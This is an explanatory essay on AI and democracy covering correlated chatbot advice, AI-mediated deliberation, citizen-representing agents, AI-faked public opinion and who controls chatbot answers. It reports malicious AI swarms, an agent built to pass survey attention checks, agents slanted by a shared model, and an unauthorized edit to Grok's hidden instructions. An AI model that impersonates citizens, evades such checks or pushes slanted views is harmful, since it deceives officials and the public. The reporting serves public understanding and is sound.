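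We can only infer how shared AI advice would affect bank runs, elections and emergencies, because the experiments so far cover games and trading. A bank run resembles the overloaded grid. Suppose a bank has 100,000 depositors and enough cash for 12,000 of them to withdraw their money in a day. A rumour gives each depositor a 10% chance of withdrawing that day. If they decide independently, about 10,000 withdraw, with a standard deviation of 95, and the bank is safe. If each pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 6,700, and the bank could easily run out of cash. Advice to move money as a precaution may therefore make sense for each depositor even if it would be ruinous for them all to follow it.

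*Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their finances in the past year. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves within a mathematical model that adding more agents cannot dilute the risk from a fault in the AI model they share. The paper uses illustrative numbers rather than market data.

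However, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, found that language models held varied beliefs when simulating investors deciding whether to pull out of a fund, which made them worse at coordinating. The programs that withdrew too much were simpler ones that learned by trial and error. A good chatbot might also calm a panic by telling depositors that insurance covers their savings.

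In elections, shared advice could defeat its own purpose, much as the traffic warning could. Suppose a candidate leads by 520,000 votes to 480,000, and the leader's supporters hear from chatbots that the race is safe enough for them to cast a protest vote for a small party. If a tenth of them do so, the leader drops to 468,000 votes and loses. At present, too few people ask for such advice to cause this. About 3% of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions in the 2026 midterms, and if the same share of the leader's supporters defected, the leader would still win by more than 24,000 votes.

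Shared advice can also help voters unite against a candidate they all dislike. Suppose Clark has 40% of the vote, Adams 31% and Brown 29%, and all of Adams's and Brown's supporters would prefer either of them to Clark. If every chatbot names Adams as the stronger challenger and Brown's supporters switch, Adams wins by 60% to 40%. But if Adams's supporters hear that Brown is stronger while Brown's supporters hear the opposite, the two groups swap candidates and Clark still wins. Several chatbots with different answers could therefore do worse than one in this case.

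An emergency may call for both kinds of advice at once. When a wildfire approaches a town with two roads out, everyone should be told to leave, but not by the same route. If each car's AI agent picks the road that is currently quicker, the agents may jam it and leave the other empty, as they did in the traffic game. Unlike a siren, a system that knows where people live could send the eastern half one way and the western half the other.

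## Can AI help large groups deliberate and organise?

A model can help a group decide by starting from what each person thinks, rather than sending everyone the same advice. The main hope is that AI will improve deliberation, where people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they decide. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that wide participation, equality and careful thought are hard to achieve together. An election lets everyone take part and counts them equally, but nobody has to think carefully first. A citizens' assembly of randomly selected residents gives its members time to think but leaves out nearly everyone else. A model can read far more contributions than any human chair, so it might allow careful discussion among many more people.

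### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults in groups of about five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

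1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the best ones from the predicted rankings.
4. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

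The choice of voting rule matters. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an example that works just as well for draft statements as for candidates. Eleven people rank four drafts:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 5 | B, D, A, C |

If a draft gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, B wins with 20 points to A's 19. If the draft with the fewest first places drops out in each round and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, C wins. But A would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, although only two people ranked it first.

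The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which always picks a draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. This suits a search for common ground. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model writes all of them.

### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. The round of criticism also helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their criticisms than when it hadn't.

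Members' own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person switching to the majority in every fifth group. It did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation, rather than AI, may have caused the change.

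People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%, more than their share of the group. Even so, groups tended to move towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in only 20–26%.

In 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual assembly with a representative sample of 200 people. After deliberation, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts, but their estimate was imprecise and pointed slightly towards an effect, so the statements may have had some influence. The assembly heard no expert witnesses,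 and the machine does not check facts.

Some critics object to the machine's goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine places too much value on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. The researchers reply that a group statement can also record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This answers the complaint about agreement better than the one about private participation, because members who never meet have little chance to build trust.

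### Later trials

An experiment with a live AI facilitator produced less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three spend five minutes discussing how to divide real money among three charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people each did one round without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised the discussion, and one with a model that stepped in when, for example, the group agreed too quickly.

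Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because groups typically scored 91 out of 100 after their first discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. However, the imbalance in how often people spoke hardly changed, and each group's three members together sent about 14 messages per round instead of 15.

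The facilitators also affected where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. The transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitator often repeated an unusual split that one member had proposed, and the others then treated it as a serious option. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its findings need a direct test, but they show how a neutral-looking summary could steer a group.

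The Habermas Machine, tested in the 2024 study, collects opinions in private and has time to revise its statements, while the facilitators in the later study interrupted a short conversation. The later study still shows that a group's satisfaction with an AI facilitator is poor evidence that the facilitator improved the group's decision.

Public consultations have already used AI on a much larger scale. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and responded to them more than a million times in 2025. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that AI turned the results into a public report in minutes rather than months. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 people answered an opening question about adult social care in the London borough of Camden. That €1 million trial combines mass online participation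 with deliberation by a smaller group.

These cases show that councils can collect and process thousands of contributions, but not that their decisions improved. Both accounts come from organisations that ran the projects. In Bowling Green, the million responses averaged about 125 per participant, or roughly 3% of the ideas, so software had to infer participants' views on the rest.

AI may also put some people off taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. A consultation that uses AI to include more people could therefore lose some of those most worried about AI.

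### What a summary leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people comment on a plan to close a bridge for repairs. Thousands complain about traffic, and one paramedic points out that the only detour is too narrow for an ambulance. A summary of the main themes will mention the traffic but may leave out the paramedic's point.

Daniel Berliner worries that AI summaries miss rare or new information, which is often what officials most need. A council that wants to know how many people dislike the closure will get a better answer from a poll, because people who comment are not typical and some comments may be fake. Comments are most valuable for facts that nobody at the council thought to ask about.

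Summaries can also hide disagreement. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare. Participants disagree about whether to put rural clinics or city hospitals first, but the summary reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Nobody notices the mistake because nobody has time to check the summary against the responses.

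Weinberg's examples are hypothetical and do not show how often this happens. The Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities is encouraging, but a minority there was typically one or two people in a group of five, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to one comment in 10,000.

Proportional representation, the usual way of helping minorities, would not save the paramedic's comment either. Flanigan and Volić describe generative social choice, in which a model writes a set of statements that represent participants in proportion to their numbers. With ten statements for 10,000 people, a group of about 1,000 who agree can expect one statement that represents them. A group of 200 would need a set of 50 statements, and a single paramedic would need 10,000. The method protects opinions that many people share, but the paramedic's point about the ambulance matters even if nobody else has thought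 of it.

It would be better for the model to group the repetitive comments and pass the unusual ones to a person. At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 comments would take 333 hours, while reading the 200 most unusual would take less than seven. A tired official reading them all might miss the paramedic's comment too. To test such a system, researchers could plant a few important comments among thousands of ordinary ones and compare how many the model and human readers find.

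### Can the centre learn what local people know?

If AI could reliably find the paramedic's comment, it would weaken Hayek's case against central planning, which was that planners lack local knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can turn knowledge that once existed only in local people's heads into data that others can own and use, and that it lets the centre process much more of it. Both changes strengthen the economic case for central control.

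If a roads engineer has spent twenty years learning which streets flood, and nobody else knows, head office has to listen to her. Once her reports and readings from drain sensors are in a model, head office can plan the repairs without her. Its decisions may be better coordinated, but she loses influence.

The argument is theoretical and applies only to recorded knowledge. The engineer may never have written down that a certain drain blocks when the plane trees shed their leaves. If she loses influence by sharing what she knows, she also has less reason to write it down or keep learning. Berliner's objection applies too, since a centre that receives every local report may still overlook the unusual one.

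### Agents that speak for citizens

Reading a council's plans takes time, even when commenting on them is easy. Some researchers therefore propose giving each citizen an AI agent that represents their views in discussions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks possible group statements. The Schulze method then combines the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

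The agents' opinions were more alike when the agents had not first interviewed their users about the topic. Opinions written without an interview had an average cosine similarity of 0.745 with others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after one. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Having more stored information about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. An agent that has no record of its user's view on the topic probably gives the model's usual answer instead.

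This evidence is indirect, because similar opinions are not necessarily wrong and only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic. Users' corrections could have shown whether the agents' opinions were wrong, but only eight of 91 users ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked.

Low and colleagues also had two models judge different ways of producing a group statement. The website's own method scored well for representing the agents but only 1.5 to 2.2 out of five for being specific enough to act on. Asking a single model for a specific statement raised the specificity score to between 2.9 and 3.9. It is unclear how much representation was lost, since one judge found the specific statement more representative of the agents than a standard summary in 26% of clear comparisons, and the other in 87%. Tessler, Evans and colleagues similarly worry that statements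 for very large groups will be bland.

Low and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jarrett and colleagues, which proposes that an agent represents a person well if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have reached with the person. The study showed that researchers can train models to come close to this standard. But an agent can meet the standard while misrepresenting its user, because a single vote rarely changes the result.

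The greater danger is that many agents make the same mistake. Suppose 520 citizens support a tax and 480 oppose it. If agents misreport the views of 5% of the people on each side, the tax still passes by 518 to 482. If they misreport 5% of the supporters and none of the opponents, it fails by 494 to 506. The second case has about half as many errors, but they all favour the opponents, as they might if the agents ran on the same slanted model.

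An agent needs to know even more to negotiate. If a resident likes both a £2 million library and a £1.5 million playground, but the town has only £2 million to spend, an agent that knows only what she likes can't tell which one to give up. Flanigan and Volić describe a ballot on which voters choose a set of projects that fits within the budget. Voters often select cheaper projects on it than on a ballot without that limit. But this ballot still shows only each person's favourite set, not which compromise they would accept next.

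In their August 2026 survey, Flanigan and Volić warn against collecting citizens' comments, having a model summarise them and treating the result as a democratic judgement. They recommend using AI to translate what people write into something a public voting rule can count. A resident could then check whether the translation matched what she meant, and anyone could check the count. The survey does not examine agents that vote or negotiate for people.

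### Organising people to act

Organising, unlike deliberating, means getting people to act together, often repeatedly and at some personal sacrifice. For example, the tenants of 60 flats who have had no heating for a month might be thinking of withholding their rent. A model can draft a letter to the landlord, translate it into every language spoken in the building, match volunteers to jobs they have time for, and draw up a plan with dates. Groups without an experienced organiser or money for a translator gain the most from this help.

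But suppose each tenant will withhold rent only if at least 30 others do. Like the protest against the mayor, a rent strike then needs common knowledge. Tenants can get this from a meeting in the hallway, but not from private conversations with a chatbot.

An AI agent might also collect promises in confidence and publish the names to everyone once 31 tenants had signed. That would work only if the tenants trusted whoever ran the agent, since a landlord would want to see the list early. A government that censors calls to gather would want such a list even more. A simple web form could do the same job, so AI's main contribution is still drafting, translating and planning.

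Using AI to draft letters also makes them less convincing as a sign of commitment. If 60 tenants write their own letters, the landlord can see that 60 people cared enough to give up an evening. If a model wrote all the letters in a minute, they are weaker evidence that anyone will withhold rent.

There is very little direct evidence on any of this. Farrell and Han (2025) observe in *AI and Democratic Publics* that there is no developed body of research on how AI affects parties, movements and other traditional organisations. Well-documented cases in which AI made a decisive difference to a protest are hard to find. The petition experiments are the closest evidence available. Models got more people to sign, especially by helping them plan, but each person signed alone and did not need to know what anyone else would do.

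### Are organised groups what democracy needs?

Farrell and Han think much of the research on AI and democracy is misdirected because it tries to combine the opinions of individuals who have no stake in the outcome, as if politics were mainly a matter of finding the best point of agreement. They argue that people form their political views as members of groups that compete for power. Losers accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time, and an assembly that dissolves after three weeks can't give them that expectation.

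Farrell and Han's main example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and white working-class people in rural areas. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some other members supported the decision. ISAIAH stayed together and the next year helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings in which leaders had practised settling their differences.

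This is one success story, and they acknowledge that most political groups today are nothing like ISAIAH and that lively civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Still, the example shows something that the Habermas Machine's experiments could not measure, because its participants were mostly strangers who lost nothing by endorsing a statement and never had to keep a promise to each other.

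Both sides of this debate cite the dispute over how American hospitals should allocate donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for years before most of them could accept a new formula. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see only one serious flaw in the process, which is that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who put it at a decade, think the long argument turned the participants into a community that could accept a compromise. But patients died while the argument continued, so a faster process would have been valuable.

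The best reply to Farrell and Han is that organised groups leave many people out. Someone with two jobs and small children has no time for a four-hour meeting every other Monday, but might answer a council's question on her phone or accept a paid place in a citizens' assembly. Assemblies can also influence ordinary politics. In Ireland, one recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in a 2018 referendum.

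Farrell and Han accept that deliberation can supplement political competition, and suggest that the Habermas Machine might help an organised group find common ground. In 2022, ISAIAH's leaders could have used it to draft a statement on abortion that both the churches and the Muslim coalition could sign. The leaders would still have had to persuade their members to support it.

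## Can AI fake public opinion?

Councils that ask residents for comments, and assemblies that draft statements from their members' opinions, need those opinions to come from real people. With AI, one operator can cheaply produce thousands of comments, letters or survey answers, each worded differently and apparently from a different citizen. If they all take the same position, the result may be a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement.

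People have tried to fake public opinion with AI on social media and in public consultations, and online polls are also vulnerable. There is much less evidence that these attempts have changed what people believe about each other's opinions.

### Why numbers matter even when nobody is persuaded

People judge what others think partly by counting voices. Suppose a councillor is unsure whether a planned bus lane is popular. She thinks it equally likely that 60% of residents oppose it or that only 40% do. She then gets 20 letters, 14 against the lane and six in favour. If each comes from a different resident, and supporters and opponents are equally inclined to write, the odds that most residents oppose the lane are

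$\left(\dfrac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{14-6}\approx 26$ to 1,

so she can be about 96% sure. None of the letters has to contain a good argument.

Suppose one man wrote ten of the letters against the lane under different names. She has really heard from five opponents and six supporters, so the probability that most residents oppose the lane is only 40%. The ten letters would mislead her about public opinion even if none of their arguments convinced her.

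Fake voices can also mislead citizens about each other's opinions. If hundreds of invented residents praise the mayor online, the 1,000 people who want the mayor to resign may stay at home because they think too few others would join a protest in the square.

People can fake public opinion without AI, but it used to require either many writers or a lot of copying, and identical letters are easy to spot. A generative model can write many different letters without a large group of writers.

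### Swarms of AI accounts

The best-known warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a *Science* article by 22 researchers (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, January 2026). It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks repeat the same message at suspiciously similar times, whereas a swarm's accounts would look like people with no connection to each other.

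Some of what the article describes has already happened. Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In experiments, AI models have shifted people's firmly held beliefs. Networks of pro-Kremlin websites publish material that seems meant more for AI models than for human readers.

The harms to democracy are forecasts, which Schroeder and colleagues call conditional claims. Swarms might make an idea look popular on both sides of a political divide, or harass critics until they withdraw from public life. They might spread doubts about courts and election commissions until voters accept a postponed election. The extent of the harm would depend on whether social media companies keep rewarding engagement regardless of who produces it. The article also identifies forces that could limit the damage. People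 may move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets, and companies would lose money if fake accounts drove their users away.

The article's main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues stress that people ran these accounts by hand, which made the operation slow and expensive, and that AI can overcome those limits. But the accounts may have failed because hardly anyone outside a small group of users saw them, in which case cheaper writing would not have helped much.

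### How far do known operations reach?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator in a Russian-linked network who used a single prompt to generate seven posts for X, six of which appeared on different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57. Six posts are a small sample, but they came from the same model at the same time, so the size of each account's existing audience probably explains most of the difference.

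The same report describes a far larger operation. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, working across more than 300 foreign platforms. One target was Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against her, but a later status report suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway, without ChatGPT. The posts OpenAI found had hardly any audience. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108 views.

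The operation also tried to silence real people. The user claimed that staff had filed thousands of complaints against the X account of a dissident, Hui Bo, and created dozens of accounts that imitated it. OpenAI found that X had restricted the real account and that impostors came up in searches for his name, though it could not confirm why. Suppressing real opinions distorts a count as much as adding fake ones. If the councillor had received the five genuine letters against the bus lane and none of the six in favour, she would have been 88% sure that most residents opposed it.

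The influence operations that OpenAI has exposed have typically reached few people. Michigan Public (2024) noted that none of the Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operations in OpenAI's first such report, published in 2024, had reached a large audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no response, which put the campaign in the lowest of six impact categories. In Argentina, an operation that defended an alleged cult leader wrote articles and then had other fake accounts comment on them, which means its own accounts made up much of its apparent audience.

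NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns using invented experts and journalists seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Newspapers already have readers who trust them, unlike new accounts. OpenAI's February report found 53 online articles attributed to "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained scholar, but no credible evidence that he exists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of the stories were published.

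These reports are an incomplete sample. OpenAI can investigate only people who use its models, and the Chinese operation also ran its own models. Careless operators are presumably easier to catch, so undetected campaigns may be more effective. Outside investigators in the United States may also have had less help. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms.

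### The 2026 midterms

Two Democratic lawmakers who had seen a classified intelligence report said Russia used AI during the campaign. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging people not to vote for Democrats. On 20 October, videos on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post had more than 1.3 million views. Researchers attributed the videos to a Russian operation called Storm-1516. AI tools from Google and Microsoft later repeated the false claims.

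Talarico won. American campaigns and their allies also used AI openly, spending $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, 90% of which came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the party's strategists think they are still learning to use the technology.

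Results like these rule out a decisive effect in the races the targets won, but not a smaller one. Talarico might have won by more without the videos, but researchers cannot observe the same election without them. View counts are also weak evidence of an effect on votes, because they do not show how many viewers were Texans or believed what they saw.

President Trump may have influenced the discussion more than any network of accounts. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes how thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines on election day and speculated that someone had caused them deliberately. The rumours faded after Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the voting machines himself, but the rumours did not spread widely again. The timing alone cannot prove that his first statement ended them.

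### Comments and letters to officials

Officials may be an easier target than voters, because a campaign needs to reach only one office, whose staff have to read what arrives. The largest known case came before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

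Two years later, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that a language model could make fake comments harder to recognise. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Weiss sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a federal consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all the comments it received. Weiss then told the agency which ones were fake. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance.

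In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators to test whether their offices would notice that AI had written some of them. Students wrote the others, and the AI emails came from GPT-3. The emails covered six subjects, including guns, schools and policing. Kreps and Kriner report in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that legislators replied to the AI emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails. On three of the six subjects, there was no statistically significant difference.

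A reply shows that the office treated the sender as a constituent, but it doesn't show that the email influenced a vote. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, so even this small difference has probably disappeared.

In June 2025 the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator voted seven to five against rules to encourage a move away from gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that many of the comments had come through an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three replied that they had not written any comments. The comments could have decided such a close vote, but businesses had also lobbied hard against the rules, and board members may have had other reasons for their votes.

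An AI-written letter can express a real person's opinion if the person named on it agreed to send it. For example, a resident might tell a campaign's software that she opposes a rule, then approve the letter it writes. The letter is a forgery if the software uses her name without asking, though it may look identical to the official who reads it.

Foreign governments have also shown interest in this method. The Chinese plan against Takaichi included emails from invented foreign residents to Japanese politicians, although OpenAI did not confirm that anyone sent them.

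American federal agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count the comments, which offers some protection against fake ones. A thousand copies of a weak argument should matter no more than one. Legislators are more vulnerable to fake letters because they care how many of their voters feel strongly about an issue.

### AI answers in opinion polls

A properly conducted poll does not depend on who chooses to write, so it could correct a false impression from letters or social media. But many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys for small payments, and AI agents can join these panels.

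In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered surveys as a person of a given age, background and politics. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions designed to catch respondents who are not reading carefully. Completing each survey cost about five cents, far less than respondents are usually paid, so someone could run such agents purely for profit.

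Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. These numbers are low because the race was close. In a poll where 480 people support one candidate and 470 support the other, eleven fake answers are enough to reverse the lead, but a careful reader would call the race a tie both before and after. To give the second candidate a convincing lead of five points, an operator would need about 63 fake answers, which is still cheap.

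Westwood's experiment showed that online checks can fail, but it did not measure how many respondents in ordinary polls are machines. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that AI had written most of the answers in their pilot, which suggests that some online research already has this problem, though they had asked for short pieces of writing rather than opinions.

Opt-in panels also had bogus respondents before chatbots existed. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they did. Most were presumably clicking through for the payment. Random clicking makes rare and absurd opinions look more common than they are. Respondents who use AI to collect the payment would add a different kind of error, because a model would tend to give plausible answers close to its usual ones.

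Panels that recruit by post from randomly chosen addresses are harder to infiltrate because nobody can volunteer for them. A genuine member could still have an AI agent fill in the forms, but one person could not easily pose as 500 members.

Open Measures notes that Democrats did better in the 2026 midterms than polls had predicted. American polls also missed badly in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the 2026 miss is not evidence of AI respondents. Elections reveal such errors, but nobody holds a vote to check a poll on support for new data centres, so a fake result on an issue like that could go unnoticed for years.

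### Is attention the real limit?

Sceptics can point to the 2024 elections, in which many experts expected AI to spread huge numbers of falsehoods. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concludes that this did not happen. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't* reviews the famous cases and finds little sign that they made a difference. In one, automated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

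Some uses of the technology were harmless or even helpful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* describes Venezuelan journalists who used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his voice to talk to voters.

Sceptics argue that reaching an audience has always been harder than producing content. Someone who reads 100 posts a day will still read about 100 if AI makes ten times as many available, and few of those will come from new accounts with no followers. Evidence from OpenAI's reports fits this argument well.

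Reach is a poor measure, however, if the aim is to fake agreement. The bus-lane letters had only one reader. If 20 of the 30 participants in a local discussion were invented neighbours, they would reach almost nobody by the standards of a national campaign, but they would make up two-thirds of the apparent opinion. People's limited attention restricts how many posts they read, but it doesn't limit the share of those posts that is fake.

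An operation can also succeed without winning an argument. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that people working for the Chinese state wrote about 448 million social media comments a year. These comments mostly avoided debate, and instead praised the country and changed the subject, often when there was a risk of protest. Other operations may aim to spread general distrust. Experts who spoke to CNA for *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm in the midterms may have been deeper division and less trust. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of fake accounts makes people doubt real ones.

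This reply has its own weakness, because if low reach does not count against an operation and its exposure counts as a success, no evidence could show that it failed. The claim about false agreement can at least be tested. Researchers could show randomly chosen people the same online discussion with or without invented participants, then ask what share of the public they think holds each view. This would measure the effect at issue here, a change in what people believe others think, which most studies of persuasion do not measure.

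### When real people look like machines

Suspicion makes genuine opinions count for less, so an operator who raises suspicion can weaken them without sending any fakes. Suppose all 20 letters about the bus lane are real, but the councillor has read about AI and assumes that half of all letters are fake, and that fakes are as likely to take one side as the other. With the same 14 letters against and six in favour, she is now only 83% sure that most residents oppose the lane, instead of 96%. To make her as sure as before, the opponents would need a lead of about 16 letters instead of eight.

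She could instead discard the letters that look artificial, but many real people now write with AI. A mother who speaks only Portuguese may have a chatbot put her complaint into fluent English, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes different writers sound more alike. Discarding polished, similar letters would silence people like her, while a forger could ask a chatbot to add spelling mistakes. Chatbots also can't be relied on to sort real images and recordings from fake ones. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own.

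The Chinese campaign about data centres shows how suspicion can spread to everyone who supports a cause. It took up a complaint that many Americans sincerely hold. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, but the company depends on data centres. A company or politician who wants to build one could now dismiss local opponents as foreign bots, and the opponents would struggle to prove otherwise.

Such accusations can work. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments were about politicians' own misconduct, so it is uncertain whether the same denial would work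 against critical letters. But letters, petitions and online comments are nearly all text, and they are much easier to dismiss as fake than a crowd outside the town hall.

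## Who controls the models, and what power does that give?

The company behind a popular chatbot can change what millions of people read, so governments, political campaigns and propagandists want to influence the chatbot's answers. Nobody outside the company controls the whole process that produces those answers, but outsiders can influence parts of it.

### Four places to change an answer

An AI company that opposes a new tax on data centres could try to make its chatbot less favourable to the tax by leaving articles that support it out of the training text. This would be slow and imprecise, because companies rarely train their largest models and cannot easily predict what removing a document will do. The company could also tell the people who rate answers to mark down enthusiasm for new taxes, but that would affect the model's answers about other taxes too.

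The quickest way for a company to change its chatbot's answers is to add a sentence to the chatbot's hidden standing instructions, which an employee can do in minutes. The company can also change what the chatbot finds on the web, for example by ranking a trade association's page above a newspaper's. The chatbot may then accurately summarise a biased selection of sources, and a user who checks the links will find that they support the answer.

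### Grok and "white genocide"

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to users of X with comments about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. Many of these users had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast's account got such a reply after asking only about a player's statistics.

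xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Someone also deleted many of Grok's replies, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports, and xAI's statement did not name the person who had made the change.

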